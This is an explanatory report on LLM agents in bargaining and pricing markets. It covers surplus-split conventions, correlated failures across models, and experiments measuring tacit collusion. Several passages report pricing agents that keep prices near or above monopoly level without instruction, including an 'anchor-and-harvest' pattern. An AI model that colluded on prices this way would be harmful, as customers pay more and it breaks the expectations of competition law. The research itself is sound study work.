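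In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how models divide the surplus. They had six models play the buyer and seller games of NegotiationArena, an existing test for negotiating agents, and then varied the surplus between 10 and 90 in games between copies of the same model. The seller got more than the buyer when the surplus was small and less when it was large, with the switch at about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

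Two models can appear to share a convention at one deal size and follow different ones at another. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 each bargain with a copy of themselves over a surplus of 20, the split favours the seller for both models. At 58, it still favours the seller for Gemini but favours the buyer for Sonnet. If a Gemini seller met a Sonnet buyer in a demand game at that size, and each claimed what it usually gets from its own copy, their claims would add up to more than the surplus. Tests should therefore include deals of the sizes that occur in the market.

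Opening offers also predicted the final price closely. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.78 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers often opened at 50 or another multiple of 5, whatever the item had cost them. If different models tend to choose the same round numbers, those numbers could serve as focal points that make mixed pairs more compatible. However, the study focuses on payoffs, so it doesn't show how often such offers led to a deal.

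### How these tests can mislead

Each percentage in the shared-resource game comes from about 160 rounds, with four rounds per game. If the rounds were independent, the gap of 12 percentage points between two copies of GPT-5 Mini and the mixed pair with Sonnet 4.5 would have an uncertainty of about 8 points either way. If the four rounds in each game always failed or succeeded together, the uncertainty would double to 16 points, and chance could explain the gap. Chance is less likely because the same mixed pair did best at all three levels. The strong-conflict results also come from only four scenarios.

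In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) evaluated each seller in 1,152 negotiations, 18 from each of 64 random seeds. Because negotiations from the same seed can be correlated, they treated the data as 64 independent groups when they calculated uncertainty. Someone comparing pairs of models can do the same by resampling whole scenarios instead of single negotiations.

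Disagreement rates need a separate figure for each pair of models, because an average can hide differences between partners. Tabacof and Joglekar trained small models to sell, using two of OpenAI's GPT models as buyers, and then tested them against one newer GPT model and one of Anthropic's Claude models. One seller improved its average score, but most of the gain came from the newer GPT model. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that the seller had learned to bargain with anyone.

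In NegotiationArena the seller always made the first offer, so the advantage of selling can't be separated from the effect of opening. Role mattered in the supply-chain study, where Qwen3-Max and its partner wasted 6 to 8% of the surplus when Qwen3-Max sold and less than 2% when it bought. A test of only one role order would have missed this difference.

**Deal rates near 100%.** A model that reaches 20 deals out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. After 480 deals out of 480, the limit is about 0.6%, or up to about 6,000 failures in a million negotiations. If hardly any negotiations fail, an analyst can't rank the pairs by disagreement rate, but a shorter deadline or stronger conflict may bring out differences. The analyst can also compare how far the opening claims exceed the total available and how long the pairs take to agree.

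Selection can also raise deal rates. Before their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept only models whose copies had reached a valid deal in all six trials of the job-offer scenario. Only 20 of 149 models passed, although the team later added some newer ones. The same-model results came from the same scenario, so the comparison largely excluded models that often fail to reach a deal with their own copies.

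A high deal rate can also include deals that an agent should have refused. In the supply-chain study, when the weakest model from each company negotiated with a copy of itself, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. Counting only failed deals would classify those contracts as successes.

**Old or small models.** In the supply-chain study's main same-model experiment, 23 of the 24 failed deals came from the three weakest models, which were also the oldest tested. The shared-resource game also used cheaper or older models, and Yao and colleagues note that they did not test the leading ones. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and by October 2026 Tabacof and Joglekar were using Claude Sonnet 5 as a buyer. The older results are most useful for choosing which pairs, scenarios and deadlines to retest with the models that firms now use.

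## Estimating the risk that many negotiations fail at once

A disagreement rate is an average, and two markets with the same average can have very different worst days. Suppose a steady market and a fragile one each have 1,000 negotiations a day in which a deal is possible. In the steady market, each negotiation has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. About 50 fail on a typical day, and more than 75 fail on fewer than one day in a thousand. In the fragile market, only 28 fail on most days, but on one day in 40 a fault shared by most of the agents makes 900 fail, so the average is also about 50 a day.

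A firm whose deal falls through can usually turn to someone else. On the fragile market's bad day, most of the alternatives fail too.

### How correlation widens the swings

Each failed negotiation counts as 1 and each successful one as 0. If the disagreement rate is d, a single result has variance d(1 − d). The correlation between the results of any two negotiations is ρ, which is 0 when a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in the other, and 1 when the two always fail or succeed together.

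The variance of the number of failures among n negotiations is the sum of n single variances and a term of ρ × d(1 − d) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the failure rate:

variance = d(1 − d) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

Without correlation, the variance would be d(1 − d) ÷ n. Correlated negotiations therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones would:

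effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 negotiations with an average failure rate of 5%.

| Correlation | Effective number of negotiations | Standard deviation of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1.0 points |
| 0.01 | 91 | 2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.9 points |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 13.8 points |

A correlation of 0.001 would be too small to notice in any single pair of negotiations, yet it makes 1,000 negotiations worth only about 500 independent ones. This effective number can't rise above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, no matter how many negotiations are added. With a correlation of 0.4, a million negotiations are worth no more than 2.5 independent ones. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use the word "floor" for the variance that remains however many agents take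 part.

Many negotiations can fail at once even when the average failure rate is low. Same-model pairs in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* failed to agree only 1.1% of the time. If failures across 1,000 such negotiations had a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation of the overall failure rate would be 6.6 percentage points, six times the average.

The correlation doesn't fully determine the worst days either. In the fragile market it is about 0.39. Another market could have practically the same average and standard deviation, but with 460 failures on one day in ten and about four on every other day. Over the worst 1% of days, the average failure rate would be 90% in the fragile market and 46% in the other. Financial analysts call this average the expected shortfall. An analyst needs to estimate how often bad days come and how bad they are, as well as the correlation.

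### How the model mix affects the swings

Suppose each model has a 5% chance per day of a fault that stops all seller agents using it from reaching a deal, and that faults in different models are independent. On average, 5% of negotiations fail, whatever the mix of models. But two negotiations can fail from the same fault only if their sellers use the same model, and for two randomly chosen negotiations the chance of that is the concentration index, H. The correlation between their failures is therefore also H, and the effective number of independent negotiations can't exceed 1/H.

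The standard deviation of the daily failure rate is then 21.8 percentage points with a single model, 15.7 with four models that have shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10%, 10.9 with four equal models, and 2.2 with 100 equal models. So a population using a single model with a good shared convention could disagree less on average than a mixed population and still have a higher failure rate on its worst days.

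This calculation exaggerates the benefit of diversity if different models tend to fail together. With one correlation for negotiations that share a model and another for those that don't, the average has the same form as the disagreement rate:

average correlation = (same-model correlation) × H + (cross-model correlation) × (1 − H)

### How similar the errors of different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

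Two models made more similar errors when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models. An analyst who grouped agents by company would have treated these two as independent.

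Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Similarly, many buyers could turn away the same seller even if their agents run on different models.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how much independent information a group of agents provides. The agents traded in a prediction market on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Traders in such a market buy shares that pay out if a given answer turns out to be right, so the price combines their opinions. The researchers also measured the correlation between agents' errors outside the market, using four families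 of small models. The correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. By the formula for the effective number, ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents on ten different models are worth about 2.2.

Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single agent trading with nobody, which was right 70% of the time. Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to the stage of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. In one pair of models that differed only in this stage, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

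The gap between same-model and cross-model correlations may be narrower for stronger models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of this correlation comes from the measure, because forecasters who give similar probabilities all err in the same direction when the outcome is surprising.

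Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was more similar between more capable models, and whether the same company made both models had no significant effect. They conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of the similarity. Begin and colleagues found that mixing models reduced the correlation more than their other remedies did, but the models they mixed were small.

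The next table shows what Begin and colleagues' correlations would mean if they applied to 1,000 negotiations. It holds the average failure rate at 5% to isolate the effect of correlation on how much the number of failures varies.

| Model mix | Standard deviation if different models fail independently | Standard deviation if their correlation is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 18 points | 18 points |
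| Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10% | 13 points | 16 points |
| Four equal models | 9 points | 15 points |
| A great many small models | 0.7 points | 14 points |

Diversity nearly eliminates the swings in the middle column but reduces them by less than a quarter in the last one, so the cross-model correlation matters at least as much as the market shares.

#### Predicting which models fail together

An analyst can look for similar models without testing every pair on the task itself. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared the texts using file compression. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share more patterns. They then subtracted the part of the result due only to character frequency.

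Pairs of models whose texts shared fewer patterns were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The rank correlation between the difference in patterns and the rate of shared wrong answers was −0.216 (uncertainty range −0.309 to −0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared wrong answers when Tieman and Markou allowed only for accuracy.

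The relationship is too weak to replace direct tests, but it could help an analyst decide which pairs of models to test first. The experiment compared models two at a time on questions with fixed answers and did not involve agents or negotiations.

### What could move many agents together

In the earlier example, every model claims 47 out of 100 on average, with a noise of 3, and 8% of encounters end in a clash. Suppose an update raises one model's average claim to 53.

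| Share of agents on the updated model | Clashes before the update | Clashes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 92% |
| 70% | 8% | 67% |
| 25% | 8% | 29% |
| 10% | 8% | 16% |

A mixed population of models has smaller shocks but may have more of them, because each model is updated separately. The evidence that this could happen in bargaining is indirect. In the experiments discussed earlier, successive versions of a model could cooperate at very different rates, but those experiments did not follow a market through an update.

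In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) represent a bad update as a shock that hits every agent on a shared model at once. They also simulated agents that handle customer sessions for a financial firm and sometimes cause losses. To cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes, a firm with a single agent would need $2,245. A firm with 256 agents would need $153 per agent if they failed independently, but $782 per agent if they shared one model. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's parameters for illustration, so the fivefold difference shows how a shared cause of failure limits the benefit of pooling risk across agents, but it doesn't estimate any real firm's losses.

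**A common prompt template.** When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one language model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. This raised the effective number of independent copies from about 1.6 to 2. Varying the instructions helped about as much as varying the temperature and did not lower accuracy.

Shared templates may be common in practice. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that builders of trading agents copy a few published designs, and that 12 of the 15 academic designs it reviews use models from one family.

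A template could give many negotiating agents the same opening offer as well as the same style. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over several terms at once and found that the final deals depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued. If a popular template had sellers' agents open 20% above the list price, many negotiations could shift in the same direction.

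**The same misleading market signal.** Evidence for this cause comes from simulated financial markets in which Ross and colleagues had language models trade one asset whose true value the experimenters set. With accurate information, more language-model traders brought the price closer to the true value. In another version, every agent read commentary in every round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models did all the trading, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

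Wang and Saxena found that each of three current models sold all its holdings after a single false headline, and that a few hundred such agents could crash a simulated market. Automatic trading halts and loss limits that didn't depend on the model prevented the crashes.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents running on different models can still fail together if they copy one another more closely in times of stress. They call that assumption a conjecture. In an experiment they cite, language models ignored their own information to follow the crowd in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for finance professionals. The experiment did not test behaviour under stress.

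### From shared errors to incompatible demands

These experiments measured wrong answers, forecasting errors, trades and financial losses, not incompatible demands. A correlation of 0.68 between two forecasters' errors doesn't imply a correlation of 0.68 between the failures of two negotiations.

A wrong answer involves only one agent, but incompatible demands depend on the total of two agents' claims, so an error that both agents share can cancel out. In the earlier example, the seller would accept 400 for the machine and the buyer would pay up to 500. If both agents use a published price guide to decide what is fair, and a mistake changes the guide's price from 450 to 470, the seller claims 20 more and the buyer claims 20 less, so their demands remain compatible.

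| Who reads the wrong price | Seller claims | Buyer claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 50 | 50 | Deal at 450 |
| Both sides | 70 | 30 | Deal at 470 |
| Only the seller | 70 | 50 | No deal |
| Only the buyer | 50 | 30 | Deal, with 20 unclaimed |

If everyone reads the same mistaken guide, thousands of buyers overpay but no negotiation fails. The risk of failure comes from a signal that reaches only one side, or from a change, like the update above, that makes both sides claim more. The trading simulations show that one signal can move many agents in the same direction, which is enough to crash a price but may not make two claims incompatible.

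Begin and colleagues calculated correlations across questions, so a high figure means that agents get the same questions wrong. In bargaining, this would mean that the same deals are hard for many agents. If the mix of easy and hard deals stays the same from day to day, the failure rate stays steady even if this correlation is high. A day with unusually many failures requires a cause that changes over time, or a sudden arrival of many similar hard deals. Correlations across questions also depend on the baseline, as Jo and colleagues showed.

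Lasting biases raise the average failure rate without making it vary more from day to day. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that several OpenAI models favoured the same side whatever the scenario. GPT-4.1-nano leaned towards the seller, and GPT-4o-mini towards the buyer. If GPT-4.1-nano sold to GPT-4o-mini in a demand game, their claims would often be incompatible, but the failure rate would be about the same every day.

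Finally, when agents can reply to each other, a shock may delay deals rather than make them fail, and how the agents respond may depend on the model. *TERMS-Bench* identified five stable bargaining styles among 13 models, including readily accepting offers, opening high and holding firm, and tending to refuse. If a marketplace shortened its deadlines, copies of a model that holds firm might all start failing to reach deals on the same day, while copies of a model that readily accepts offers would continue to make deals.

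### Estimating the size of a bad day

A marketplace with daily records can estimate the correlation directly. For a large number of negotiations, it is roughly:

ρ = (variance of the daily failure rate) ÷ [d(1 − d)] − 1/n

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 negotiations a day, an average failure rate of 5%, and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in the daily rate. The correlation between the outcomes of any two negotiations on the same day is then about 0.018, and the daily rate varies as much as it would with about 53 independent negotiations. Weekly cycles and changes in the goods traded also add to the variance, so the analyst should compare similar days.

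Records can miss rare causes. In the fragile market, a 60-day record has a 22% chance of containing no bad day. Such a record would show a failure rate of 2.8%, with no more day-to-day variation than if negotiations failed independently. It would understate both the average failure rate and the risk that many negotiations fail at once.

The analyst can instead create the cause in a test, running the same scenarios with the old and new versions of a model, with one template for all agents and with each owner's own instructions, and with a false price shown to neither side, one side or both. For each cause, the test should record the total of the two claims and the share of negotiations that fail. The analyst still has to judge how often each cause occurs. If the update in the earlier table affected a model used by 70% of the agents for one day a year, it would add 0.16 percentage points to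 the average annual failure rate, but about 670 of that day's 1,000 negotiations would fail.

Releasing an update in stages reveals such a fault early. Suppose all agents run on the model that claims 47, and the supplier first moves 5% of them to the version that claims 53. The clash rate rises from 8% to 12%. With 1,000 independent negotiations a day, this increase is about five standard deviations, so the marketplace could detect it within a day and stop the release before the other 95% of agents switch.

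## Checking whether easy agreement becomes collusion

Agents that find a common point without discussing it make fewer incompatible demands, but the same ability lets competing sellers keep their prices high. Suppose three sellers each own a machine like the one in the opening example and would sell it for anything above 400, and a buyer would pay up to 500. If the sellers compete, each can win the sale by asking a little less than the others, and the price falls towards 400. But if each seller's agent expects the others to insist on 455 and therefore does the same, the buyer pays 455 whichever seller it approaches.

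Negotiations don't fail under either easy agreement or collusion, so only the price distinguishes the two. Researchers have mostly studied tacit collusion in simulated markets where sellers post prices.

### The standard pricing experiment

Most of these experiments use a market that Calvano and colleagues designed in 2020 to study an older kind of learning program, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) explains. Two or more firms sell similar products. In each period, every firm's agent sets a price without knowing what the others will charge, and a formula determines how many customers each firm gets. Cheaper firms get more customers, but not all of them, because the products differ a little. Some customers buy nothing if every price is high. The agents then see all the prices and their own sales and profits, and the next period begins. They never see the formula and can't send each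 other messages.

The benchmarks are the competitive price, at which no firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, at which the firms' combined profit is as high as possible. In Lee's version, with four firms and a cost of 1.00 per unit, the competitive price is 1.33 and gives each firm a profit of 0.08 per period. The monopoly price is 2.05 and gives each firm 0.20.

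The collusion index places the actual profit between these two:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the firms earn 0.14 each, the index is 0.06 ÷ 0.12, or 0.5. An index of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means monopoly profits. The index can be negative either because firms charge too little or because they charge so much that customers leave. If all four firms charged 3.00, each would earn about 0.03 and the index would be about −0.4, although customers would be paying far more than under a monopoly.

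Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran this experiment with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and Garra (2026) reports in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that they claim to be the first to do so. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 each set prices for one of two firms over 300 periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. One version of the instructions repeated the profit goal, and another added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Across 21 runs of each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to the monopoly level.

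In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the profit-goal version with GPT-5.2. The average price in the two-firm market was 1.79, compared with about 1.47 under competition and about 1.93 under monopoly.

The effect was weaker when Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit-goal instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the other version of the instructions, the average price was below the competitive level.

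### What keeps the price up

A common high price is less stable than a convention for splitting a surplus. In the demand game, neither player gains by leaving an exact split, whereas at the monopoly price any one seller gains by undercutting the others. If one firm in Lee's market cuts its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at 2.05, its profit for that period rises from 0.20 to 0.34. If the rivals then charge the competitive price from the next period on, the firm gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later period.

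Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this reasoning to calculate how patient sellers must be to sustain a high price. They measure patience by the discount factor, which is how much a seller values a unit of profit in the next period relative to one now. In a market with two sellers, each seller keeps the high price if:

discount factor ≥ gain ÷ (gain + chance of detection × loss per period)

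The formula gives a minimum discount factor of about 0.54 for Lee's market if rivals always notice a price cut, and about 0.70 if they notice it half the time. High prices are therefore harder to sustain when a seller is impatient or when its rivals can't see its prices.

Some evidence suggests that language models take the threat of a price war into account. Fish and colleagues reset completed runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's price rose by about 5% of the difference between its cost and the monopoly price. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. They also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but this can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

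### Lee's experiment with one model or several

Lee compared sellers that all used the same model with sellers that used different ones. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was its company's cheapest, and Lee set it to its lowest reasoning level.

The experiment covered 11 market compositions, each with four firms. Four compositions used one model for all the firms, six used two models for two firms each, and one used a different model for each firm. Lee ran every composition 20 times, for 200 periods each time, and measured the results over the last 50 periods.

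The next table gives the averages. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of the last 50 periods. The customers' index is 1 if customers do as well as at the competitive price, 0 if they do as badly as under a monopoly, and negative if they do worse.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) | Customers' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.21 |
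| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.85 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.91 |
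| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.94 |

In the one-model markets, Claude and Gemini earned most of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, while DeepSeek earned about a quarter of it.

Mixing models had no significant effect on average, with an index of 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across one-model markets. However, different combinations had opposite effects. Gemini and Claude together scored 0.92, higher than either model on its own. Claude and DeepSeek together scored 0.33, below the average of 0.52 for their one-model markets. The market with all four models had an index close to zero.

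Lee traces these differences to the first 30 periods. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, while DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average and GPT at 1.87. Prices then fell as the agents undercut one another. After period 30, Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing their prices, so the market stayed at the price it had reached. Markets with two Gemini firms tended to settle at a higher price because Gemini started high and stopped cutting early.

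The evidence for an effect in any single two-model market is weak, because none of those effects remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The fall in the four-model market is better supported, since it was almost the same size in two separate batches of runs and remained significant in one of Lee's two tests.

The 11 compositions also leave out many possible markets, such as three Claude firms and one GPT firm. If each of the four models ran a quarter of all sellers and each market had four randomly chosen sellers, three quarters of markets would have a composition that Lee did not test. Averaging over pairs of models, as in the formula for the disagreement rate, would not make up for the missing tests, because a single model can determine the outcome for the whole market.

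#### Agreeing on a bad price

In two of the one-model markets, customers did worse than under a monopoly, but successful collusion had little to do with it. All four Gemini agents opened at 3.00, and in 4 of 20 runs the price stayed there, which left each firm with less than half of the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome that nobody had a reason to leave, but each firm would have earned more by cutting its price, whether alone or together with the other three.

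Copies of a model often give the same answer to the same question, and these agents had all chosen the same price, but it was bad for everyone. Unlike the river where Schelling's two commanders stop, this price stood out only because every copy had chosen it.

The GPT agents failed differently, and their prices never settled. In 14 of 20 runs prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and in two runs they fell below cost. The agents' written plans included no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to the other firms' prices, so nothing pulled prices back once they had moved.

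GPT firms also affected markets they shared with other models. Of the 100 runs with GPT firms, 11 settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. Gemini settled in 19 of 20 runs on its own, but when two of the four firms in a market with Gemini were GPT, 19 of 20 runs did not settle.

The average price and the customers' index show that customers in the GPT market paid more than a monopolist would have charged. Judged by the collusion index alone, the market would seem more competitive than a competitive market.

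#### Who earns the extra profit

Of the three models that kept prices high, Gemini raised the price but earned the least in mixed markets, and DeepSeek usually earned the most. When the two shared a market, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. This six-cent difference shifted more than a quarter of the possible extra profit from each Gemini firm to each DeepSeek firm.

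Claude ranked between them, and GPT earned less than whichever model it was paired with. In the market with all four models, Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, and the rest of the order was the same.

The gap persisted because Gemini seldom responded. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini firm, the firm cut its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude. So prices in these markets stayed high mainly because the agents stopped changing them, and less because they punished price cuts.

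Fish and colleagues found a similar division when they paired two copies of GPT-4 with different instructions. One agent, told that lower prices increase sales, charged less than its rival and earned more. Both charged more than the competitive price.

These results make it harder for a regulator to decide which firm should be liable. Lee points out that the firm that led prices up gained little, while a firm that only followed gained the most.

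### Differences in patience, information and algorithm

Keppo and colleagues found that several kinds of difference between sellers weaken collusion. They used the same type of market with two sellers, both running a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 periods. They measured the price lift, or how far the final price was above the competitive price.

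| Sellers | Price lift |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
| Two impatient copies | about 0% |
| One patient and one impatient copy | 10% |
| Two patient copies, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A 32-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model, both patient | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |

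The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents a discount factor of zero, so impatient agents counted only the current period's profit. Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action tends to earn.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. But when they paired a patient seller with an impatient one, the price lift was 10%, about halfway between the 22% for two patient sellers and the 0% for two impatient ones. The price fell because one seller was impatient, and it would have fallen further if both had been. So the table does not show that a difference in patience lowers prices by itself. The same doubt applies to information, because the study did not test two sellers who both lacked their rival's prices.

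Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left the price almost unchanged but slowed agreement, which took 458 periods on average, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model. The larger model held a fairly steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually moved towards it. Prices never settled in the two Q-learning conditions. The language model tried to keep its price stable, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually cut its price.

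In a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, prices were above the competitive level whenever at least one seller was patient. Two patient copies priced 57% above that level, at 2.31, well over the monopoly price of about 1.93. The increase was 36% when one seller was impatient and 42% when the sellers had unequal information. Two impatient copies priced 29% below the competitive level, so the mixed pair's 36% increase was far above the 14% midpoint between the patient and impatient pairs.

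#### More sellers

With more copies of the 32-billion-parameter model in the market, the reported price lifts were 36% for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. Those figures use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, as the benchmark. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five under the same demand formula. Measured against these prices, the lifts are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Extra sellers still made agreement harder, since four took 542 periods to settle and five never did, but they lowered prices relative to the competitive level by much less than in the published figures.

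### Pairs from different companies and different set-ups

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared same-model and mixed pairs in a different market. Two firms each decided how much of two products to make, and the total amounts determined the prices. Firms can collude in such a market by dividing it, with each concentrating on a different product. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), depending on how much more divided the market was than it would be between competing firms.

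| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two copies of Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Mixed pairs scored 3.22 on average and same-model pairs 2.98. Each figure in the table comes from 15 runs, and scores typically varied by about one point between runs, so chance could explain the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that using models from different companies does not reliably disrupt collusion.

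The same model can also behave in opposite ways depending on how its owner sets it up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested two set-ups in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In the first, the agent received every firm's recent prices and set a new price each period. In the second, it received only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, set the probabilities from which software drew its prices. Customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when two agents used the first set-up, and 95% when they used the second.

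In a market where products differ, the team changed one feature at a time to find out which mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price cut the price index (similar to the collusion index, but based on prices) roughly in half, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so these effect sizes are rough.

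Hiding prices isn't a reliable remedy, though. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. It followed its rival's prices up, usually charged a little less, and earned 71% of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest, because one agent keeps the price high and the other profits by slightly undercutting it. They ran each mixed market only once, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

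### Which differences lower prices

These experiments seem to conflict about whether diversity protects customers, mostly because they varied different things. Lee and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed which company's model each seller used, and found no reliable effect on average. Keppo and colleagues gave sellers different goals, information or algorithms, and prices fell. When they changed only the size of the model, prices hardly changed. Bichler and colleagues kept the model the same but changed the information it received and how often it acted, which shifted prices from near the monopoly level to near the competitive one.

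The changes that lowered prices removed something collusion needs. An impatient seller isn't deterred by the threat of a price war, a seller that can't see its rivals' prices can't punish a cut, and a Q-learning program doesn't respond to attempts to keep prices stable. Two language models from different companies can still value future profits, see each other's prices and go along with a stable price. This explanation fits all four studies, but no experiment has varied the company, the goals and the information together.

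A market that uses several companies' models may still have high prices. Pairs of different models may clash less often than pairs of the same model, as they did in the shared-resource game, or just as often. Neither result shows whether customers pay more.

#### Telling agents not to collude

Evidence on whether written prohibitions prevent collusion is contradictory. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave agents a fixed set of rules against collusion, and the average collusion score fell only from 3.10 to 3.02. With an automatic system that detected signs of market division and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions, the score fell to 1.82 and the share of severe cases from 50% to 5.6%.

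Garra found that a warning reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level.

But when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, its prices fell to about 1.04 in three of four conditions, barely above the cost of 1.00 and far below the competitive price of 1.47. The instruction eliminated the collusion but also most of the sellers' profit. The market, the model and the wording all differed between these tests, so a firm can't assume a prohibition that works for one model will work for another.

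### Separating useful agreement from collusion

An auditor can tell easy agreement from collusion by checking who it makes worse off. The table compares a buyer and a seller who avoid a failed deal in the opening example with four sellers who raise their prices from the competitive to the monopoly level in Lee's market. The amounts in the second row are per potential customer.

| Agreement | Sellers | Buyers | Total |
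|---|---|---|---|
| A seller claims 55 and the buyer accepts 45 | +55 | +45 | +100 |
| Four sellers charge the monopoly price | +0.48 | −0.66 | −0.18 |

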